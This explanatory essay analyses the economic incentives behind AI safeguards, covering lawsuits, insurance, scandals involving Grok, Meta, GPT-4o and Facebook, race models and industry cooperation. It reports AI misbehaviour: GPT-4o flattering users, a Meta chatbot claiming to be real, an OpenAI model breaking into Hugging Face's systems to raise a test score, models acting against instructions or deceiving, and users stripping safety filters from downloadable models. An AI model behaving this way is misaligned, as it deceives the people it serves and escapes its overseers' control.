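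On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, while OpenAI tells the public that ChatGPT is safe. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the suits follow the consumer protection approach that won New Mexico $942 million. The states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

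OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". That request makes commercial sense, because teenagers who dislike OpenAI's restrictions can move to a chatbot without them. The teen protections may help OpenAI in court, but they don't show whether its earlier statements were true.

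### Whether liability rewards ignorance

The 377 flags strengthened the Raines' case because they suggested that OpenAI could have known Adam was in danger. If OpenAI had not used flagging software, his parents would have had no flags to cite, so fear of lawsuits might discourage companies from looking for harm.

Suppose a company that does no monitoring expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. Monitoring would cost $1 million and prevent 30% of the harm, which would reduce damages to $7 million. But if the company's records showed that it knew about the remaining cases, juries might award 50% more, or $10.5 million. The company would then pay $11.5 million in total, $1.5 million more than if it had not monitored.

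Some laws give companies a reason not to look for problems, because certain duties apply only to what a company knows. The main US children's privacy law applies to a general service only if it actually knows that a user is under 13. At the federal trial in August, a former Meta engineer said Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13, according to ABC News. US law also requires internet companies to report child abuse images they know about, but not to search for them.

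Many companies search for those images anyway, and the national clearinghouse received more than 20 million reports in 2024, so fear of knowing too much is only one influence. Negligence law also limits how much a company gains by not knowing, because a jury can consider what a careful company *should* have known. A chatbot company that had never checked for suicidal users would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful.

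British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Months before the shooting, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account for violent content but decided that the activity didn't meet its standard for telling the police. If OpenAI had never checked the account, it would have had no such decision to defend. Punishing every wrong decision could also lead it to report thousands of harmless people, such as novelists.

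One remedy is to require companies to monitor how their products are used. In the invented example, if the jury also added 50% to the damages when a company had failed to monitor, failing to monitor would cost the company $15 million, compared with $11.5 million for monitoring. The New Mexico judge imposed a similar requirement by ordering Meta to improve how it detects users' ages. But a monitoring requirement can expand into an obligation to read everyone's conversations.

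Another remedy is to protect companies that monitor in good faith. If a company's records couldn't be used to increase the award, monitoring would cost it $8 million in total, less than the $10 million it would pay without monitoring. US law applies a version of both remedies to banks, which must watch for suspicious transactions and are protected from lawsuits for reporting them. The protection needs a condition, such as requiring the company to respond reasonably to what it finds. Otherwise, a company could record every warning, ignore them all and escape the extra damages.

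### What insurers do

Insurance can weaken the effect of lawsuits. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million in damages, and a $3 million filter would reduce them to $4 million. Without insurance, the company would save $3 million overall by buying the filter. But if a policy covers all damages for a fixed premium, the filter doesn't reduce what the company pays. The company then has a reason to buy it only if the insurer lowers the premium by more than $3 million or refuses to cover the company without the filter.

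Many insurers have preferred not to cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

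Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once, because a faulty model can give the same bad answer to thousands of customers on the same day. They also have few past claims to base prices on.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although a person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 2% of what Meta may pay the states. OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. A company that pays its own damages has more reason to prevent them than one with generous insurance, at least until the damages exceed what it can pay.

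Ordinary liability policies cover accidents rather than deliberate choices. A Delaware court agreed with Meta's insurers on this point and ruled that they didn't have to defend the company in the social media cases. A company that knowingly leaves a danger in its product may therefore lose both the lawsuit and its insurance coverage for it.

Some specialist insurance policies reward safeguards. Munich Re tests an AI system before insuring its performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers cover of up to $50 million linked to the results. Insurers don't usually publish prices, so outsiders can't tell how large a discount a company gets for using a particular filter.

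Cyber insurance shows how such conditions can spread. After a wave of ransomware claims around 2020, many insurers began requiring customers to use a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of this step, and the customer agreed to give up the coverage. But a second login step mostly protects the business that buys the policy. The new AI policies also mainly cover businesses against errors by their own AI systems, so they give a model developer little reason to pay for a filter that protects strangers from scammers.

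## What public scandals change, and for how long

A public scandal can, within days, give a company a reason to protect strangers, long before a court could make it compensate them. Typically, someone exposes a harm, the press spreads the story, and officials start asking questions. The company then makes a promise and introduces a safeguard, which it may later keep, weaken or drop. To judge a scandal's effect, we need to know what the company promised, what it built, whether it lost users or revenue, and whether the safeguard still worked a year later.

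| Scandal | Exposure | First official step | First safeguard | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 17 March 2018 | 17 March: the Massachusetts attorney general announces an investigation | 4 April: Facebook limits the data apps can collect | 18 |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | None for months | 28 April: OpenAI starts withdrawing the update | 3 |
| Meta's chatbot rules | 14 August 2025 | 15 August: a US senator opens an inquiry | 29 August: Meta restricts chats with teenagers | 15 |
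| Grok's sexualised images | 31 December 2025 | 2 January 2026: India's IT ministry sends X a formal order | 8 January: X limits image-making to paying users | 8 |

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking the platform's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

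The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about three million. It also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which suggests about 23,000 overall. Given the sample size, the true number could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

X's first restriction greatly reduced the number of images, but critics said X was now charging for abuse. A week later, X said in a statement quoted in PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* that Grok's account would no longer let anyone, including paying users, edit real people into revealing clothing. The account then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

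On the weekend of 10 January, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, according to DW. The Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after talks with X (Daily Tribune, *Malaysia lifts Grok ban*, 2026). Indonesia restored access around the start of February in return for a written commitment, according to Geo News (2026).

Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), sometimes telling it that the people in the photos hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance. Rival chatbots refused similar requests, so the technology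 to block them existed.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexualised images and videos still on Grok's platform, some of them photorealistic. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI, which makes Grok, removed the links Wired had found. Users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked.

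The scandal seems to have attracted users at first. Worldwide daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to figures in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin). On 6 January, X's head of product announced the platform's highest engagement ever. He didn't mention the images, and people may have come to X for news of the US capture of Venezuela's president three days earlier.

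Grok downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, Social Media Today reports. Part of that fall reversed the January surge, but April downloads were also about 45% below the late-December rate, which Big Technology puts at around 500,000 a day, or 15 million a month. The figures may not be strictly comparable. Between January and April, Grok also dropped from second to fifth among chatbot apps by daily users, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

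Rivals were growing quickly, so the restrictions probably caused only part of the fall. In the US, downloads didn't rise again until August, when xAI released a new model (Apptopia, *GenAI Chatbots*, 2026). If the restrictions drove many people away, Grok lost more users to the safeguard than to the scandal, which would make its owner reluctant to add another safeguard.

The scandal increased safety spending, at least nominally. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them over Grok.

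Regulators have kept pressure on X for longer than the countries that blocked Grok. French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*). Ofcom's investigation was still open in October, when it entered its decision phase (The News International, 2026, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*). By then X had fixed a separate fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. The European Commission hadn't reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok.

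Almost a year on, X says that Grok's protections are "designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of real people, but some victims don't want to depend on that. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, alleging that it had weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, so the company now has a legal reason to keep its restrictions there after the press loses interest.

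### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rulebook for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called those passages mistakes and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

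Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised. One let a chatbot write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Another let it invent a damaging story about a living person if it said the story was untrue. Meta also still allowed romantic roleplay with adults. On the same day, Reuters described the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairments, who fell while hurrying to meet a flirtatious Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real.

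Meta deleted the passages on children, which were the hardest to defend in public, but kept the rule that applied to the man who died, which allowed romantic roleplay with adults. Deleting the passages on children also had almost no effect on how much people used the chatbots, while blocking romantic roleplay for adults could have reduced use a lot. Reuters reported that Mark Zuckerberg had earlier complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

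Meta made more restrictive changes after officials became involved. Two weeks after the story, and days after 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety, Meta said its chatbots would stop discussing romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it promised parental controls. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial over child safety, it announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters until it had built a new version.

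Meta tightened its restrictions over the five months after the scandal, probably because the approaching trial kept attention on the subject. A year after the story, the New Mexico judge's order made some limits on the chatbots mandatory, so Meta can't quietly drop them while the order stands.

Evidence of a lasting drop in use is hard to find. In August 2026, Meta AI was the second most used chatbot app in the US, with 17.7% of daily users, according to Apptopia. But these figures are weak evidence about teenagers, who could also chat with the characters inside Instagram.

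### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during training, and people often reward agreement. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for flattery and went ahead with the launch. It promised to add such tests, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and to take testers' impressions more seriously.

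In November 2025, the New York Times published a fuller account of the update, based on interviews with current and former OpenAI employees. Staff had chosen this version, known internally as HH, from several candidates because people who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the model's tone thought HH flattered users and tried to prolong conversations too much, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

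After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March that also flattered people. The larger improvement came in August with GPT-5. OpenAI said that flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, but restored it for paying customers within days, after some users who were attached to it protested.

The scandal hadn't visibly reduced use. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in the spring of 2025 and 800 million in October. Commercial pressure came afterwards, when the head of ChatGPT worried that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and OpenAI set its growth target. A company in that position has to keep justifying the safeguard despite concerns about growth, long after press coverage has ended.

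OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the flattering model, from ChatGPT in February 2026, within a year of the scandal. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, so retiring it reduced use very little. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether the launch tests would block a popular model, because OpenAI decides what counts as a pass.

### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz, which also collected data on the friends of people who took it. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million.

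Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in the ten days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, but recovered by 10 May. In the second quarter, its revenue was 42% higher than a year earlier and its daily users were up 11%. Daily users in Europe fell by three million, which Facebook blamed on the EU's new privacy law. In July, the shares fell 19% in a single day after Facebook warned of slower growth and higher costs, including for safety and security. Investors may have minded the cost of the response more than the scandal itself, although the growth forecast was probably the main reason for the July fall.

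In a Pew Research Center survey a few months after the story broke, 42% of adult Facebook users in the US said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone. Some had done so before the scandal, and deleting the app doesn't close the account. Separate Pew surveys found that 68% of US adults used Facebook in early 2018 and 69% did a year later.

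Zuckerberg promised to investigate apps that had collected large amounts of data and to restrict what developers could get. Facebook then suspended tens of thousands of apps. In 2014 and 2015, it had already closed the loophole that gave apps data about users' friends, so the quiz could no longer have collected data the same way. The new limits also kept valuable data away from possible competitors, so Facebook gave up little by keeping them. A promised tool for clearing browsing history did not reach everyone until January 2020, and it disconnected the history from a person's account without deleting it.

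The most durable change came from the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook. The company paid $5 billion and was required for 20 years to review new products for privacy, undergo outside assessments and keep a privacy committee on its board. But in 2023 the FTC accused Meta, as the company was by then called, of failing to comply fully.

### Why some responses last

A company must keep paying to run a filter after public attention to a scandal fades. Suppose the filter costs $5 million a year. Without it, the company expects to lose $12 million in the first year after the scandal, and this expected loss halves each year. The filter saves the company money in the first two years, but in the third year the expected loss is only $3 million, so the company saves money by dropping the filter.

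A safeguard can outlast public attention to a scandal if a court order or law keeps the company's expected loss high, as the FTC did at Facebook. It can also last if dropping it would cause a new scandal. If Meta again allowed its chatbots to have romantic chats with children, reporters would have an easy story, but nobody outside xAI would see an engineer slightly raise a filter's cutoff.

Few studies isolate the effect of a scandal on platform use or safety spending, so the closest substitute is research on data breaches. In a 2021 paper on cyberattacks, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues found that when attackers took customers' financial information, shareholders lost much more than the attack's direct costs. Sales growth slowed at large companies and retailers, and the attacked companies strengthened their risk management and cut chief executives' bonuses. But the victims were mostly customers,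 who could take their business elsewhere. Most of the women in Grok's pictures had no such option, because leaving X wouldn't stop someone else from uploading their photos.

### Harms that never become scandals

People remember the scandals that changed something, so they can overestimate how often scandals lead to lasting safeguards. Suppose 100 products cause serious harm, ten of them cause scandals, and six of those scandals lead to lasting safeguards. Someone who remembers only those six would think scandals always lead to safeguards, even though four did not and only six of the 100 harms led to one. A history of scandals also leaves out companies that paid for good safeguards early, because reporters had nothing to expose.

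Grok was undressing people in images long before the scandal. A worker on its image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress someone were common from the spring of 2025 and that Grok complied with about 90% of them. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers, and a post about the problem in June got more than 27 million views. X introduced its restrictions only after Grok had publicly posted millions of images.

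The flattery scandal began with funny screenshots. The worst harm happened in private conversations, and it took the Times until November to find nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Lawsuits made some of those conversations public, but a victim of phishing usually has no chatbot conversation to show anyone.

Failures in reporting abuse are even less visible. xAI sends tips about AI-generated child abuse images to the US clearinghouse that collects them. According to the clearinghouse, more than 90% of xAI's tips are useless because they lack key information (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Nobody using Grok would notice the missing information, even though it could stop the police from finding an abuser.

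## Competition between developers and safeguards they share

If a company adds a safeguard that its customers dislike, some may leave for a rival that doesn't have it. Two companies can therefore both go without a safeguard even though both would gain if they adopted it together.

### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B sell similar chatbots, and each can add a filter against fraud for $10 million a year. Each filter makes the public trust chatbots more, which is worth $15 million a year to each company, whichever one pays for it. But if only one company has a filter, it loses customers worth $20 million a year to the other. The table shows each company's yearly gain or loss.

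| | B adds a filter | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A adds a filter | A gains $20m, B gains $20m | A loses $15m, B gains $35m |
| A doesn't | A gains $35m, B loses $15m | Neither gains anything |

A and B are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each is $15 million better off without a filter, whatever the other does, so neither adds one, and each misses out on the $20 million it would gain if both did.

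If customers preferred the safer chatbot, and $10 million of business moved to the company with the filter rather than away from it, each company would gain by adding a filter whatever the other did. A law would have the same effect if it made each company expect a fine of more than $15 million for not having one.

Reducing a filter's false positives can matter more to a company than reducing the cost of running it. If the running cost fell from $10 million to $1 million, the only company to add the filter would still be $6 million worse off, because it would still lose $20 million in business. If fewer false positives also cut the lost business to $4 million, the company would be $10 million better off.

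The companies also face this choice every year. If each keeps its filter only as long as the other does, a company that drops its filter gains $15 million once and then loses $20 million a year. But this prospect deters a company only if each can tell whether the other's filter is running.

### Two accounts of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more dangerous contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a safe winner is as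 bad for a team as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8, the other team could win with a safety level just below 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to the other team, more than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. With e = 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

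Knowing more about the race makes it more dangerous. Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and e = 0.5. If two teams know neither their own skill nor their rival's, both choose full safety, because reducing safety would increase the danger more than their chance of winning. When both teams know both skill levels, the average risk is about 42%, since the leader often finds its rival close behind.

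These results depend on the assumptions that one winner takes everything and that safety never helps a team win. Several chatbot companies can prosper at once, and customers who leave one can return the next month, so the model fits a race for one decisive breakthrough better than it fits a dispute over fraud filters.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), because they think companies and governments can change the incentives. They write that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to cooperate, gains more when everyone does, loses less when it cooperates alone, gains less by defecting while the others cooperate, or loses more when nobody cooperates.

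In the table above, a company does better without a filter even if it is certain that its rival will add one, so trust alone is not enough to make it add a filter. But suppose customers punish a company that breaks a joint promise, so that cheating gains it $15 million instead of $35 million. Adding a filter is then more profitable if the company is more than 75% sure that its rival will do the same. Audits and published test results can give it that confidence, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' race model more information only increased the danger. The results differ partly because the teams in that model learn about each other's skill, while an audit shows a company whether its rival is keeping a promise.

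### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for preventing AI catastrophes. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a rewrite on 24 February 2026, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

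The company now promises to delay models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it will match their precautions. Both promises apply only to models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first promise resembles the race model, where a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead.

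Anthropic still promises some safeguards regardless of what other developers do, including filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. That promise had become cheap to keep, since Anthropic's newer filters add about 1% to computing costs. The company dropped another promise, which could have made it lose its place among the leading developers.

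Critics see a financial motive. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic made the commitment when it was worth $4 billion and removed it when it was worth $380 billion, but doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the removal. Competition also grew over that period, so the timing doesn't show whether money was the reason. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", citing the February decision.

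Anthropic's argument is strongest if its presence at the frontier makes the industry safer. But every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause. As a partial check on such reasoning, the policy requires Anthropic's board and an independent trust to explicitly approve its risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway.

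The promises to delay may have little effect in practice. Anthropic warned in an amended share prospectus on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met that definition. But with OpenAI and Google close behind, it would struggle to show that no competitor will soon catch up, and it has limited means of checking all its competitors' safeguards.

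### Models that companies delayed

Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It wanted the leading companies to take part and to be able to prove credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The day before that statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

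In July, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition by AI company staff. The AI Daily Brief lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

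Anthropic also paused training after its Mythos 5 model took real-world actions against instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the petition for both companies' pauses. But each pause followed an incident with the company's own model, and a developer has selfish reasons to stop and investigate when it loses control of its software.

OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It gave up some sales by waiting, but business customers don't want an AI agent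 that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI protects its customers than that it will pay to protect people who aren't its customers.

Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced at the end of November, is harder to explain by such immediate concerns, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or about $184 million a day. If the next model raised that by 10%, a six-week delay in receiving it would cost the company about $770 million. The cost could be much lower, because smaller-scale research is continuing and Anthropic can keep selling its existing models.

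Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This supports Anthropic's claim that one developer can't achieve much by slowing down alone. Amodei presented the delay as a demonstration, alongside a proposal for laws setting speed limits for the whole industry. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices pressure others to copy them.

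Amodei's best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The account is plausible, because a company can lose a valuable engineer over a policy that few customers notice. But Amodei is judging his own strategy, and he concedes that it works better for a leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

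### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as first filed on 26 October, describes the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters, so outside investors can't vote to scrap an expensive safeguard.

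That structure doesn't require Anthropic to keep the safeguard either. Experts told the Associated Press that the filing leaves the company wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Anthropic's finances could make that test difficult. Rijo reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. It must make many of these payments even if its sales fall, but many of its customers pay by usage and can leave quickly. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

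*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months came from customers who broke its policies or terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. Meta's much-disputed estimate for scams and banned goods was 10.1% of its revenue.

The two figures cover different conduct. Some outside experts think much of Anthropic's violating revenue comes from distillation (training rival models on Claude's answers). Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop this, regardless of any concern for outsiders. Its figure may also include money from accounts it later closed, so it doesn't show how much abuse the company chose to tolerate.

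Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself, and that it will slow down only if the industry does. The training delay a month later partly contradicts the claim about slowing down. The claim about self-improvement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for speed limits on it, unless those limits also apply to Anthropic's rivals.

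### Tools that companies share

Companies can share some safeguards without slowing down or giving up customers. The oldest example is the database of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from files. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, gives a resized image nearly the same fingerprint as the original. A clearinghouse keeps the fingerprints of known child abuse images, and each company compares new uploads with the list, so companies don't have to send each other the images. Large platforms have kept a similar database for terrorist material since 2017.

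In November 2023, the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, launched Lantern to help companies detect when the same abuser is active on several services, which a hash can't show. A member that catches someone grooming children can share signals such as the person's email address or username. Other members then look for matches and investigate under their own rules. During the pilot, the file storage company Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

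AI companies have begun similar exchanges. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. An attacker banned from Claude can open a ChatGPT account the same day, so a warning from Anthropic can save OpenAI weeks of investigation.

OpenAI released a free child-safety detector in November 2026. A detector can recognise abuse material that isn't in any hash database, which matters more now that AI can generate new images. Small companies would find it especially hard to build their own image detector, because possessing child abuse images to train it is generally a crime. Once a developer has built such a tool, giving it away costs little.

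Sharing safeguards works well against child abuse material because the material is illegal almost everywhere and hardly any legitimate customers would leave because a company removed it. So a company gains little by "cheating", in Askell and colleagues' terms. Ten companies could also split the cost of a $10 million detector and pay $1 million each.

Developers that share a safeguard can't split the revenue each loses when customers leave. Each company still has to run a shared detector, review its flags and answer appeals. Some tools also don't transfer between models. The probe in Anthropic's newest filter takes little compute because it uses Claude's internal calculations, so OpenAI would have to build its own, although the two companies could share test cases. Abuse monitoring is even harder to share, because it depends on private conversations that business customers won't let even their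 own AI provider keep.

Companies should also avoid pooling the final decision to ban someone. If one company wrongly bans and reports a user, and 20 others ban him automatically, he loses access to 21 services. Lantern reduces this risk by having its members treat a signal as a reason to investigate. This is more expensive than an automatic blocklist because each member pays for its own investigation.

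### Models that anyone can download

An agreement between the leading developers doesn't bind people who run a downloadable model on their own computers. The model's developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but can't force users to run its filters, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. When Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, people could switch off its safety filter by editing a little code.

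Downloadable models limit what a shared safeguard can achieve. Suppose every large AI company adopts a fraud filter that blocks 1,000 scammers, and 400 of them switch to downloadable models. The filter still stops 600, but if 900 had switched, it would stop only 100. Legitimate customers who dislike the filter can switch too, so the companies could lose business even if none of them breaks the agreement.

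Kreps asked whether competition from Chinese models that "likely will tell you whatever you want" will lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails. The answer probably depends on the harm each guardrail prevents. The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so if a company filters an ability that only the newest models have, misusers can't get it from a downloadable model for at least those months. Much older models can write phishing emails, so a filter on those prevents less harm and a company has less reason to pay for it.

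### When cooperation looks like collusion

Competition law can also discourage developers from cooperating. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, as the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The economic concern is serious, because customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

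US law generally requires an agreement, and companies that act alike haven't necessarily made one, so the subscribers will need to show more than a series of similar speeches. If they prove an agreement, a good motive may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. It held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

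Sharing information about attacks carries much less antitrust risk. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can also usually lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict them all.

The antitrust risk depends on how companies organise a slowdown. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when one developer finds a dangerous capability in a model, it pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. Each developer could decide for itself under public pressure, or the pause could be coordinated through an advance agreement, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. An advance agreement makes it more likely that everyone will pause, but it also gives a plaintiff the clearest evidence of collusion.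 A legal requirement avoids most of that problem, but lawmakers might not pass one in time.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. A broad exemption could let the largest companies agree on "safety" rules that keep smaller rivals out. But while the law is uncertain, AI companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they expect to spend years defending it. The advertisers' alliance that X sued shut down within days of the lawsuit, long before a judge dismissed the case.
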